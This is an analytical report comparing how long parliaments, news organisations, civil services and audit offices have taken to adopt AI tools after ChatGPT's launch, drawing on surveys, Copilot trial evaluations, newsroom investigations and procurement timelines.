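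Denmark's parliament told COSAC in early 2026 that it had made Copilot available to its administrative staff. It could not yet name any benefits because the tools were still new, so the roll-out was probably recent.

The administration of the Sejm, Poland's lower house, adopted rules on AI in November 2025 that are binding on its employees but not on elected members. The rules cover every kind of AI tool, including AI features in office software and systems based on open-source models, and an annex gives examples of what is and isn't allowed.

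The Spanish Senate has transcribed its sittings automatically since 2020, well before ChatGPT. Manuel Pereira, the Senate's IT director, told the IPU's seminar that people were already using generative AI before there was any governance. Before starting new projects, the Senate worked on guidelines, agreed a framework contract with a technology company so that later projects could start faster, and chose to run AI on its own hardware, mainly for security. Running AI this way would suit open-weight models well. In February 2026, the guidelines for the Spanish parliament as a whole were still awaiting final approval.

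| Legislature | Official step | Date | Months since ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House | Ban on Copilot | March 2024 | 16 |
| US House | Roll-out of Copilot announced | September 2025 | 34 |
| Polish Sejm | Binding rules for staff | November 2025 | 36 |
| Danish parliament | Copilot available to administrative staff | By February 2026 | At most 39 |
| Spanish parliament | Guidelines awaiting final approval | February 2026 | More than 39 |

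About three years therefore looks typical for a legislature that has given its staff general access to AI or adopted binding rules on it. Judges in England and Wales had Copilot Chat somewhat sooner, within 29 months. The table leaves out legislatures that have not yet taken either step, so the average for all legislatures must be longer.

Adoption could take longer in the Dutch Senate. By February 2026, it had tried several public AI tools in a pilot that nearly half its employees joined, and it was drawing up a two-year project plan. If it keeps to that plan, it will finish more than five years after ChatGPT's launch. The Dutch House of Representatives, which does most of the parliamentary scrutiny of ministers, had no AI tools and had given no training. Similarly, the Czech Senate was using external AI tools, while the more powerful Chamber of Deputies was still considering whether to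 adopt any.

IPU's advice may add to these delays. According to Rey, a political scientist who writes a newsletter on parliaments, the 2026 report recommends that parliaments modernise by working on governance first, then data, then technology. At the conference where IPU presented it, Unathi Thosago, chief information officer of South Africa's parliament, argued for working on all three at once. Rey agrees, because AI can digitise old records and label bills consistently, so a parliament would get its data in order sooner by using AI than by waiting until the data is tidy. This argument is good for published records, where mistakes are easy to correct and there is nothing to leak, but weaker for draft bills and closed committee hearings.

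A parliament can put governance first and still deploy AI. Rey's *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (2026) describes how Mauritius's National Assembly set up its rules, then produced a generative AI portal that works from its own structured records. A user who asks such a system where a bill stands gets an answer based on the parliament's records of which committee has it and what has happened to it, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have to rely on other sources.

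A parliament that has already adopted a chatbot may have to go through much of the same process again for AI agents. The Rome meeting recommended that parliaments redesign their working processes before introducing agents, and decide in advance who will supervise them and at which points. Participants also thought contracts would have to change, with parliaments setting goals and limits for an agent instead of specifying a product in detail, as they normally would.

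### Members and staff who don't wait

The officials in Rome said shadow use was pervasive and growing among both staff and members. Some members had bought AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside their institution's contracts and data agreements. Several parliaments became responsible for purchases they had not expected to manage.

This testimony comes from people who have to deal with the problem, and it includes no numbers. Good numbers would be hard to get because the use is undeclared and a parliament's IT department can't reliably count it. Few parliaments had rules on AI when this use began. In the IPU's 2024 survey, 14% of parliaments had internal rules on AI and 11% were subject to laws on its use.

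Shadow use probably helps oversight more in a legislature than in a court. Rules for staff, like the Sejm's, don't apply to members, who are not employees. Much of what members need to challenge a government is also public, including bills, budgets, ministers' answers and agencies' annual reports. An opposition member can give a ministry's published accounts to a chatbot one evening and question the minister the next week, without sharing any confidential documents. The adoption lag for this kind of work can be close to zero.

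Committee investigations depend on unpublished evidence, drafts and private hearings, and the IPU warns that free public tools may use what people type into them to train future models. Rey adds that a consumer chatbot has no access to a committee's own record, so a staff member who drafts a memo with one is working outside the institution. Committees, which usually hold a legislature's powers to summon witnesses and demand papers, therefore have to wait for official tools if they follow the rules.

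Undeclared use also makes errors harder to trace. Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires every institutional document to carry a colour-coded label showing how far AI was involved, and bars anyone from citing a fully automated document as an official source, however good it is. The rule still depends on people honestly reporting how they used AI.

The advice from the Rome meeting was to compete with shadow use instead of banning it, since people turn to unapproved tools when the approved ones don't meet their needs. One institution had built a library of connections that let unofficial tools reach infrastructure it had tested. This lets the institution see at least some of the unofficial use.

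Official tools take longer partly because they could disclose confidential material. A personal chatbot normally has access only to what its user gives it, but an assistant built into a parliament's office software may be able to read emails, working files and unpublished committee papers. The officials in Rome feared that it could put confidential material into a text meant for publication, which would break parliamentary rules. Labelling sensitive documents so that the assistant excludes them would help, but only if the parliament already labels its documents consistently.

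## How long have journalists and newsrooms taken to start using AI?

Journalists started using AI sooner than judges did. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms* (Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher, 2025) found that 56% of UK journalists used AI for work at least once a week in autumn 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's launch. More than a year later, the figure for US federal judges was 22.4%.

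The researchers took the names of 40,040 journalists from a commercial media database and emailed a random 18,263 of them up to ten times. The survey ran from late August to early November 2024 and produced 1,004 usable responses. The Reuters Institute, which published the results, puts the response rate at 5.5% or somewhat higher, since many invitations never arrived. About 22% of the judges responded to their survey. The journalists who responded were older than those in the census and more often men. Older journalists use AI less and men use it more, so these two biases shift the estimate of AI use in opposite directions. But the survey can't measure AI use among the people who didn't respond.

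The wording of the question made a large difference. The 56% comes from a question that listed 31 tasks and asked journalists how often they used AI for each. Just before that, the survey had asked how often they used AI in their journalism generally, and only 34% said at least weekly. The share who had never used it was 36% on the general question and 16% on the list. Thurman and colleagues think the list helped journalists remember when they had used AI. The survey's definition of AI also included rule-based automation, so an old grammar checker could count.

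Journalists were ahead of the public even on the general question, which gives the more cautious estimate of the lag. Weekly use of generative AI in the Reuters Institute's six countries reached 34% in about June 2025, eight or nine months after UK journalists did. If the 56% is right, journalists' lead is about two years or more, because the public was still at 51% in September 2026. Both estimates overstate the lead, because the public's survey counted only generative AI.

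The results came out in November 2025, a year after the fieldwork ended, so they describe journalists working with the models of 2024.

### What UK journalists use it for

The most common use was turning speech into text, which 49% of journalists did with AI at least monthly. Translation followed at 33% and copy-editing at 30%. Fewer used AI for the substance of a story: 22% for research, 16% for ideas, 16% for headlines and other parts of articles, 12% for checking facts and sources, and 10% for first drafts.

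Thurman and colleagues found that 81% of journalists had never used AI to analyse data or documents, which is probably the task on the list closest to investigating someone powerful.

On the general question, 43% of business reporters said they used AI at least weekly, compared with 21% of lifestyle reporters. The survey had too few people on other beats, such as government and crime, to compare them. Staff and freelancers used AI about equally often once the researchers allowed for age and gender. Freelancers have no employer to supply or approve tools, so this suggests that official approval had little effect on who used AI.

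*Gulf between AI journalism hype and concerns at the coalface revealed* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that 59% of journalists who used AI daily said they spent too much time on low-level tasks, compared with 37% of those who never used it. AI may create chores, such as checking its output, or journalists with many chores may be more likely to use AI. Either way, the survey offers little sign that journalists had gained time for investigations.

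### Newsrooms are behind their reporters

AI use by individual journalists had spread much further than changes in how newsrooms work. A fifth of journalists didn't know whether their main outlet had integrated AI into its processes. Of the rest, 60% said it had to some extent, but most of those described the integration as limited. Only 4% called it extensive or full. The Reuters Institute cautions that these are shares of journalists, several of whom may work for the same outlet, but it thinks more than half of newsrooms had probably integrated some AI. That would mean most UK newsrooms had some official use within two years of ChatGPT's launch, though some of it may be automation that predates ChatGPT.

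Integration differed little between types of outlet. Journalists at newspapers and online-only outlets reported moderate integration more often than those at broadcasters and magazines, and large groups were ahead of independent outlets. Publicly owned media had more rules and training but less integration. About 70% of their journalists reported guidelines on most of the issues in the survey and 57% reported AI training, compared with about 40% and 29% at commercial outlets. Like the courts, publicly owned media seem to have written rules before they changed how they work.

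Some journalists probably hid their use of AI from coworkers. Research was the fourth most common task that journalists used AI for themselves, but only the eighth most common that they had noticed others in their outlet using it for. Thurman and colleagues suggest that some journalists may not feel comfortable telling coworkers that they use AI for research.

*Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey of newsroom leaders, also found that many newsrooms used AI, but in limited ways. It covered 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April 2026, and was conducted for the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. Newsrooms were recruited by email, LinkedIn and direct invitation, so the sample probably favours those interested in AI. About 78% used AI for transcription or translation, but for most other tasks the share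 was between 21% and 40%. Apart from transcription, no more than 4% let AI do any given kind of task on its own.

In 57% of these organisations, nobody inside the newsroom was responsible for AI. Among the 22% with an AI role embedded in the editorial team, almost half said that both knowledge and use of AI were widespread, a higher share than under any other arrangement. Such a role may help spread AI, but newsrooms that already favour AI are also more likely to create one.

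### Other surveys, including the Global South

Journalists in poorer countries may use AI just as much, with even less official support. *Journalism in the AI era* (Radcliffe, 2025) surveyed 221 journalists in more than 70 countries in late October and early November 2024 for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that trains journalists. It found that 81.7% used AI in their work, but only 13% said their workplace had an official AI policy. Of those who used AI, 57.6% had taught themselves.

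All the respondents had attended the foundation's training and had chosen to answer a survey about AI, so they are probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Radcliffe also reports that 49.4% used AI daily and 30.6% weekly. These appear to be percentages of the roughly 170 respondents who used AI, which would mean about 65% of all respondents used it at least weekly.

Two public relations companies have published newer figures. Cision surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets, and 21% did not use AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier (Abramo 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). In Muck Rack's 2026 survey, 18% did not use AI, down from 23% (Media Minute, *Tool Of The Trade*). Only 28% used AI in an earlier Muck Rack survey (MarTech Series, *Muck Rack Survey*), but that survey's question was different, which may explain some of the increase.

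| Survey | Date | Any use | At least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurman and colleagues, general question | Autumn 2024 | 64% | 34% |
| Thurman and colleagues, list of tasks | Autumn 2024 | 84% | 56% |
| Radcliffe | Autumn 2024 | 82% | About 65% |
| Cision (Abramo) | 2026 | 79% | Not reported |
| Muck Rack (Media Minute) | 2026 | 82% | Not reported |

The 2026 figures are no higher than those UK journalists gave in 2024 when shown a list of tasks. Both companies recorded growth on their own measures, so adoption has not necessarily stopped. But "any use" is close to its ceiling and is no longer very informative. None of the 2026 surveys included a question that would update the weekly figure.

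### What shows up in print

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined published articles rather than using a survey, so their results don't depend on people responding or being honest. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Pangram classified about 9% of the articles as at least partly AI-written, with 5.2% AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing.

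To see how often Pangram wrongly flags human writing, the researchers tested it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, about 190 of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged from 2025 would be false positives, or about 1%.

The 9% is a reasonable estimate, but the 0.1% error rate makes it look more certain than it is. The test used opinion pieces from three national newspapers, while most of the 2025 articles came from smaller papers. In a sample of 1,000 articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same result for 98% of those Pangram labelled human but only 78% of those it labelled AI. Russell and colleagues think this is partly because the two programs treat mixed texts differently. Some of the researchers also work for Pangram's maker.

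Reporters and newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure in only seven. They could find no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers.

A detector can find AI-written text whose author would not admit in a survey to using AI. Researchers can also run it on old articles, which lets them follow adoption over time without having surveyed anyone at the start. In the opinion pages of the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the share of articles flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Much of this came from guest writers, such as politicians and executives, and regular columnists hardly used AI. Russell and colleagues also followed ten reporters whose flagged share rose from about zero before 2023 to over 40% in 2025, but these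 reporters are clearly far from typical.

But AI detectors can't detect most of the uses journalists reported in the surveys. If a reporter uses AI to search 10,000 contracts and then writes the story unaided, the article will look human-written. This probably explains why only 4% of the 34,608 writers in the American sample had any flagged work, while most journalists in the surveys say they use AI.

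AI-written text was also less common in reporting that scrutinises people in power. Pangram flagged 28% of weather articles, compared with 5% of those on crime and justice. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. The researchers found invented or false claims in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of 100 labelled human. A newspaper that quickly adopts AI to fill its pages could therefore become less reliable.

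### Investigations that used language models

The Pulitzer Prizes, American journalism's best-known awards, have required entrants to disclose AI use since 2024. Five winners and three finalists disclosed using AI in 2026, a record, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners*. They used it mainly to search large sets of documents. The Associated Press, for example, used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology.

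The *New York Times* disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-5 for checking. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the 2026 prizes were for work published in 2025, so the work was published no more than five months after the model's release. The *Times* was upgrading, and it already had money, AI tools and people to run them, so a newsroom starting from nothing would take longer.

That is the only one of these cases where it is easy to estimate how long after a model's release reporters used it, because accounts of investigations often leave out which model the reporters used. The accounts more often include enough detail to work out how long the reporters took once they had the documents.

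In February 2025, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica started looking into Senator Ted Cruz's database of more than 3,400 science grants that he called "woke", according to Ornstein, the newsroom's managing editor. The reporters told an AI model to read each grant for themes that might have caught the attention of someone looking for "wokeness", and not to guess if it was unsure. Staff then confirmed every detail and contacted everyone named, according to ProPublica. They had published by April, so the work took about two months at most.

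Someone outside a newsroom can be just as quick to use AI. A committee of the US House of Representatives released 33,295 pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, most of them images of documents in no clear order. About a month later, a volunteer had used a language model to transcribe and summarise them and put a searchable database online, according to 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files*.

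The Justice Department later released about 3 million pages. The *New York Times* worked through them with Cheatsheet, an internal spreadsheet-like tool that lets reporters run AI workflows the paper has already vetted, such as extracting quotes or classifying records. Cheatsheet has supported dozens of investigations, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. The work was still not quick even with the tool ready, and the revelations so far covered only a small fraction of the files' contents, according to a Reuters Institute article on how five news organisations were searching them.

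AI can also help reporters cover places they rarely visit. Lambertini and colleagues report that the *Philadelphia Inquirer* built a tool that transcribes videos of public meetings, which helps its reporters follow many local councils and school districts.

Newsrooms sometimes start using AI for a task late because the task rarely comes up. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) reports that 2025 was the first year Norwegian news sites used generative AI to develop their election quizzes, which match readers with parties. This was 34 months after ChatGPT's launch, but Norway had held no parliamentary election in between.

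### Why newsrooms need fewer approvals

A privately owned newspaper doesn't have to follow public procurement law or get government security authorisation. In the UK survey, 57% of journalists said their outlet used only tools from other companies, so most newsrooms can adopt AI by buying a subscription. Legal, compliance or copyright concerns were a barrier for 21% of the newsrooms that answered Lambertini and colleagues' question on the subject, while two thirds of the European parliaments that told COSAC about their challenges named data protection, legal or ethical concerns.

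Newsrooms can also check a tool's results instead of certifying the tool. ProPublica could use a model that made mistakes about the grants because its staff confirmed every detail before publication. A judge can check citations but usually can't phone witnesses or look for new evidence, so courts have more reason to demand a reliable tool from the start.

News organisations still have some bureaucracy. Only 6% of the newsrooms in Lambertini and colleagues' survey let individual desks, such as politics, decide on spending for new projects or technology. Dmitry Shishkin, an adviser to the study, complained that technology and marketing chiefs choose the tools that journalists have to use. But the most common barriers were a lack of skills (61%), cultural resistance (52%) and not knowing what to use AI for (45%).

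### What money and source protection still prevent

Money was a barrier for 29% of those newsrooms. Money probably matters more for building tools than for buying subscriptions, because a tool like Cheatsheet needs developers. The *New York Times* can pay for developers, but 35% of the surveyed newsrooms were cutting editorial costs. In the UK, half of journalists at large media groups said their outlet offered AI training, compared with 14% at independent ones.

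An Arizona State University report on 160 newsroom AI projects from 2022 to 2025 found that newsrooms worry most about AI's threat to their business but have built the least to deal with it (discussed in Werdmuller, 2026, *A landmark study of AI in newsrooms*). In poorer countries, even basic access to AI can be a problem. Nearly half of the 38 or so non-users in Radcliffe's survey gave lack of access as a reason for not using it.

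Protecting sources limits which documents a reporter can give to a commercial model. Public records pose little risk, but a leaked file can identify the person who leaked it. In *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself*, Lee recommends Google's document-search tool Pinpoint for public files but advises against using it for private data, because Google gets a copy. The same concern applies to any AI service that runs on another company's computers. The risk is greatest when the story is about the company that supplies the AI, because the reporter could be giving that company the evidence before publication.

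The Associated Press's investigation shows that newsrooms can use language models on leaked files. A newsroom can do this without sending the files to an AI company if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, but small newsrooms are the least likely to have the computers and staff for that.

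## How long have civil services taken to start using AI?

Most civil servants carry out the decisions of ministers or a president by paying benefits, collecting taxes, running prisons and drafting laws. A smaller number check those decisions. Auditors examine how departments spend public money, inspectors investigate misconduct, and government lawyers tell ministers when a plan would be illegal. Any official can also refuse an unlawful instruction, which at least forces whoever gave it to find someone else to carry it out.

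A ministry that adopts AI doesn't necessarily become a better check on anyone. A tax office that uses AI to choose whom to investigate gets better at carrying out orders, including bad ones. It may also need fewer staff, which leaves fewer people who could refuse an order or report it. According to Brookings, the Trump administration explicitly linked AI to cuts in the US federal workforce through its Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). For checks on power, it matters most how long government auditors, inspectors and lawyers take to adopt AI, but most figures on government use of AI don't count them separately.

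### What US agencies report

US federal agencies must list their AI uses in inventories. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Some of this growth probably comes from better reporting, because the White House budget office clarified its instructions in both 2024 and 2025.

Of these uses, nearly 60% of those whose stage was known were still being planned or piloted. If the proportion was the same for the rest, roughly 1,500 were in full operation.

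Agencies with more than 15,000 employees accounted for 76% of the uses, up from 69% a year earlier. Their average rose from 114 uses to 211, while the average for agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees rose from four to five. The small agencies include some that check the rest of the executive branch, such as the Office of Government Ethics, which polices conflicts of interest. These numbers don't show whether the small watchdogs are keeping pace, because a small office needs fewer tools and one chatbot counts as one use whether 50 people have it or 50,000.

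The inventories mostly show agencies using AI to exercise their powers. Law enforcement accounted for 54% of uses at the Department of Justice and 36% at the Department of Homeland Security. Brookings' totals cover whole agencies, so they don't show how many uses belong to inspectors general, who investigate fraud and misconduct from inside the agencies. Inspectors general also have a more obvious problem than a lack of tools, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025.

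Agencies fill in the inventories themselves, and do so inconsistently. Some listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, and some listed the same tool several times for different offices. The inventories leave out any use of AI by DOGE. The Department of Defense and certain intelligence agencies are exempt, and no agency has to report national security uses, so the gaps are largest where outside checks are already hardest.

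Agencies must give extra information about "high-impact" uses, meaning those that form the main basis for a decision. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation, agencies left out some of the required information about how they were managing the risks. Offices also disagree about which uses are high-impact. Within Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency decided that a tool wasn't high-impact if its output wasn't the main basis for a decision, while the border agency labelled similar tools high-impact. So an inspector or a congressional committee could not rely on the inventories to find the uses that most need checking.

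### Access and use in the United Kingdom

In autumn 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch, 37% of the UK government bodies that answered an official survey had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them. These figures come from *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) by the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament. *AI not widely used in government* (Horton, 2024) adds that 87 bodies answered the survey, that 70% of them were piloting or planning AI, and that only 21% had an AI strategy.

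Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports a different survey, in which all 30 departments said they used AI by 2026, up from 81% a year before. Only 30% had told their staff in general to use it. The article quotes a partner at a public relations firm and doesn't explain how the survey was done. Like the IPU's 88% for parliaments, the survey's main result is the share of institutions that use AI, not the share of people who do.

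The official staff survey is much better evidence. It ran from 23 September to 21 October 2025 and drew 343,961 responses from 102 organisations. Overall, 27% of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*).

Anyone who saves an hour every week with AI must use it every week, so 27% is a minimum for weekly use if respondents judged their savings correctly. Weekly use among the public in the Reuters Institute's six countries passed 27% in about December 2024. If the British public is close to the six-country average, UK civil servants were at most about ten months behind the public. The true lag is probably shorter, because some officials use AI every week but save less than an hour.

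The share of staff who reported saving an hour or more varied widely between organisations. It was 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, at least half at the Treasury, and 6.5% at the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service, which supplies the staff and buildings for Scotland's courts.

Access to tools explains only part of how long civil services take to start using AI. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, made the free version of Microsoft's Copilot available to all its staff in April 2025, according to its report *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). About six months later, 22% of its staff said AI saved them an hour a week, though others may have used it for smaller gains. Low confidence may have been one obstacle. In October 2025, only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work, according to the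 Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025), a government blog post announcing a training programme.

Other officials had the opposite problem and resorted to shadow use. In a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants by the think tank Re:State, 30% said they used AI in their work. Of those, 59%, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, used tools from outside their department at least some of the time (Hill, 2026, *Why we need a Scaling State*). Hill also reports that the tax authority's first chief AI officer admitted being unable to track what its staff were using.

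The government has been slow to make buying AI easier. The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, made a recommendation about AI procurement. The government moved its target date for acting on it from January to September 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

### What the office assistant trials found

In late 2024, 22 months after ChatGPT's launch, the UK government started a three-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 officials in 12 organisations. This paid version of Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and can search any file its user has permission to open. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives the overall results. Two of the organisations, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Business and Trade, also published their own evaluations.

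About 80% of licence holders counted as "active", which only required using Copilot once in 30 days. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used Microsoft's usage data to measure use over shorter periods. On average, 64% of the department's 1,000 licence holders used Copilot in a given week and about 30% on a given working day. Some of the others were on leave. But roughly 70% of the licences had gone to volunteers, so weekly use would probably have been lower if the department had given everyone a licence.

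Surveys make use look higher. In the Government Digital Service's survey, 82% of the 7,115 respondents said they used Copilot at least several times a week, but the keenest users were probably more likely to reply. In a similar Australian government trial, one in three participants used Copilot daily and 86% wanted to keep it, yet the official evaluation's *Evaluation findings* describes use as moderate.

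The three British evaluations reached different conclusions about how much time Copilot saved.

| Evaluation | Licence holders | Comparison with non-users | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 in 12 organisations | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549, volunteers and nominees | Survey of 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000, about 30% chosen at random | A few interviews and observed tasks | Varied by task, with no robust evidence of higher productivity |

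The 26-minute saving is users' own estimate. Each user picked one of several ranges, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and the Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints. Just over a third of licence holders answered. If the rest saved no time, the average across all licence holders would be about nine minutes.

The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed users and non-users, then adjusted for differences such as their jobs, grades and attitudes to AI. This should remove some of the bias caused by users' enthusiasm, and the resulting estimate was lower. But it still relied on self-reports, nobody had measured people's work before the trial, and those who volunteer for new software may differ from their colleagues in ways that surveys don't capture.

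The Department for Business and Trade asked its staff to keep a diary of each task for a week, and 300 did. From the time Copilot saved, it then subtracted time spent on output that nobody used and on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. Before this adjustment, Copilot appeared to save 1.5 hours each time someone generated an image. Afterwards, it added half an hour. Copilot still saved 1.3 hours when someone drafted a document.

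The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, against almost 42 for the others, and scored higher for accuracy. But they took longer to analyse data in Excel and made more mistakes, although the diaries had recorded time savings from Copilot on data analysis. With so few people, differences in skill could explain either result. The mismatch is still a reason to be cautious about the diaries and the other two evaluations, which had no observed tasks.

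The way a department introduces a tool may matter a great deal, but the three evaluations can't establish that it does. Hill infers it from the same software producing different results in three departments, but each evaluation used a different method, and the Government Digital Service's trial included the other two departments. The Department for Business and Trade also said that productivity was not a key aim of its evaluation and that it had collected little data on it. Its conclusion reflects a lack of evidence and shouldn't be read as a finding that Copilot made no difference. By autumn 2025, at least half of its staff said in the civil service survey that AI saved them an hour or more a week.

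Copilot seemed to help least with some of the work that checks power. Legal and policy staff at the Department for Business and Trade found it less suitable because their work depends on nuance and exact wording. Copilot users also did worse in the observed data analysis tasks, and data analysis is a large part of an auditor's job. These results describe the Copilot of late 2024. The evaluations came out five to ten months after the trials ended, so departments that waited for the evidence were deciding about a newer product than the one tested.

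### Oversight comes last in most countries

Governments in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, use AI far more for administration than for oversight. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), which has data for 36 countries, excluding Germany and the US, found that 86% used AI for internal processes and 75% for public services, but only 36% for policymaking and 33% to strengthen oversight and accountability. Two years earlier, 70% used it for internal processes, 67% for public services and 33% for policymaking. The OECD did not ask about oversight then, so its data can't show whether that use has grown.

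The figures are labelled 2025 but mainly describe 2023 and 2024. They cover all kinds of AI, including systems much older than ChatGPT. In 64% of countries, the government used generative AI for at least one purpose, most often to help officials draft text or find information. Some governments use commercial products such as Copilot, and others run open-weight models on their own machines.

The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, which examined 200 examples across 11 functions of government, offers two explanations for the low oversight figure. One is that oversight involves higher stakes and needs better data. The other is that fewer people do it, since only certain offices are responsible for oversight, while almost every public body delivers services or runs internal operations. The first fits these figures better. The second is a good reason to expect fewer oversight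 tools, but it doesn't explain why two thirds of countries reported none, since a single tool anywhere in the government would have counted. However, the survey covers central governments and may have missed tools at independent audit offices.

OECD (2025) found that many government AI initiatives never get beyond the pilot phase. In the later survey, only ten of 36 countries had measured the impact of any of their AI uses.

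Singapore, which is not an OECD member, appears to have gone further in making AI part of routine government work. In Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), 85% of Singapore's public servants felt confident using AI, 73% were clear about what they could use it for, and 58% knew exactly whom to ask about a problem. Public First credits shared platforms and approved tools from central agencies. In Saudi Arabia, also outside the OECD, 65% of public servants had access to AI tools supplied for whole organisations.

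These figures measure confidence and access, not weekly use, and they are probably too high. Google sponsored the survey, which covered 3,335 people in ten countries, or about 330 per country. In the American sample, 76% used AI in their personal lives and 72% of those also used it at work, so at least 55% of the sample used it at work. Gallup put the share of American public-sector employees at 43% in late 2025, even counting people who used AI only a few times a year. If the survey over-represented keen users in the US, it may have done so in Singapore too.

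Saudi Arabia is also an absolute monarchy. AI may make its officials much faster at their jobs, but few of them can restrain the ruler.

### Auditors are behind the departments they audit

The UK's main public auditor, the National Audit Office, plans to make AI a routine part of its work between 2030 and 2035, at least seven years after ChatGPT's launch. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (August 2026) sets out this timetable and describes the first stage, which began in 2025, as one of clear rules, a secure environment and "early but uneven adoption".

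| Step | Date | Months since ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UK officials start the Copilot trial | September 2024 | 22 |
| Department for Work and Pensions gives all staff free Copilot | April 2025 | 29 |
| NAO rolls out Copilot and basic AI training | 2026–27 (planned) | 41 to 52 |
| AI use becomes normal in the NAO's priority work | 2027–29 (planned) | 50 to 85 |
| AI becomes routine across the NAO's work | 2030–35 (planned) | 86 or more |

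The NAO audits the departments that took part in the Copilot trial, and its own roll-out comes at least a year and a half after theirs began. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the trial was temporary and covered a small share of officials, and the NAO already had some approved, low-risk uses. The NAO's standard for "routine" use is also demanding. It requires lasting benefits and controls that have become part of normal management, whereas most surveys count a weekly chatbot user as a regular user. By that looser standard, the NAO will probably reach routine use in the 2027–29 stage or sooner, so a lag of four to seven years is a fairer reading of its plan than one of seven or more.

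Even four years would put the NAO well behind the ministries. Auditors have good reason to be careful, since a department could use one figure invented by AI to discredit a whole report. But if departments use AI to produce more contracts, accounts and justifications in the meantime, auditors will have to examine them with mostly older methods.

The National Audit Office (NAO) also has to learn how to audit AI. In 2026–27 it expects to have only a small number of case studies on government AI. From 2027 it plans to apply consistent methods wherever AI affects services, financial management or major programmes. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) advises the committees that oversee risk in public bodies on what to consider when their organisation plans or expands its use of AI. An audit office can do this work without using language models, but it needs staff who understand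 how they fail.

Brazil, a candidate for OECD membership, shows that auditors aren't always the last to adopt AI. Its Alice system, which is older than ChatGPT, continuously scans public purchasing for signs of fraud, error and waste. According to the OECD, Alice analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits of contracts worth about €4.15 billion. The OECD also credits it with cutting the time to process an audit from 400 days to eight. These figures don't show how much fraud the auditors confirmed. Alice was easier to introduce than a general-purpose assistant would be, because it does one job on one kind of document and an auditor can check each warning against the original contract before accusing anyone.

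## Which steps between a model's release and its official use take the most time?

For a company new to the US government, security authorisation used to be the slowest step, taking two to three years. Reforms since 2025 have cut that to well under a year for at least some AI products. If an agency needs new money, the longest wait is now often for budget approval. Once an agency has an approved product, it can get a newer model within days of its release.

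The table gives a typical time for each step in a first adoption and shows what an upgrade has to repeat. Published US figures support the times for budgets and security authorisation, but the other times are rough estimates.

| Step | First adoption | Newer model in the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 18 to 30 months for new money | Not repeated unless the cost rises |
| Tender | Weeks under an existing contract, months for a new one | Not repeated if the contract covers upgrades |
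| Security authorisation | 2 to 3 years on the old US route, about 8 months for ChatGPT on the new one | Formerly 4 to 12 months, now a notice after the change |
| Legal and data review | Weeks to months | Repeated if the data terms or uses change |
| Connection to old systems | None for a separate chatbot, possibly years for a tool that needs live records | Mostly not repeated |
| Hiring and training | Months to recruit, then regular training | Training partly repeated |

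Adding up the rows would overstate the total time because the steps overlap. An agency can write its rules and train its staff while the supplier goes through security checks.

### Budgets and tenders

US agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, according to Brookings, so they have to forecast what AI will be able to do by then. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, agencies could first budget for a chatbot in about April 2023. They could spend that money from the start of the fiscal year on 1 October 2024, 22 months after the launch. If a model comes out just after planning has started, agencies have to budget for it in the next round, so the longest wait is about 30 months.

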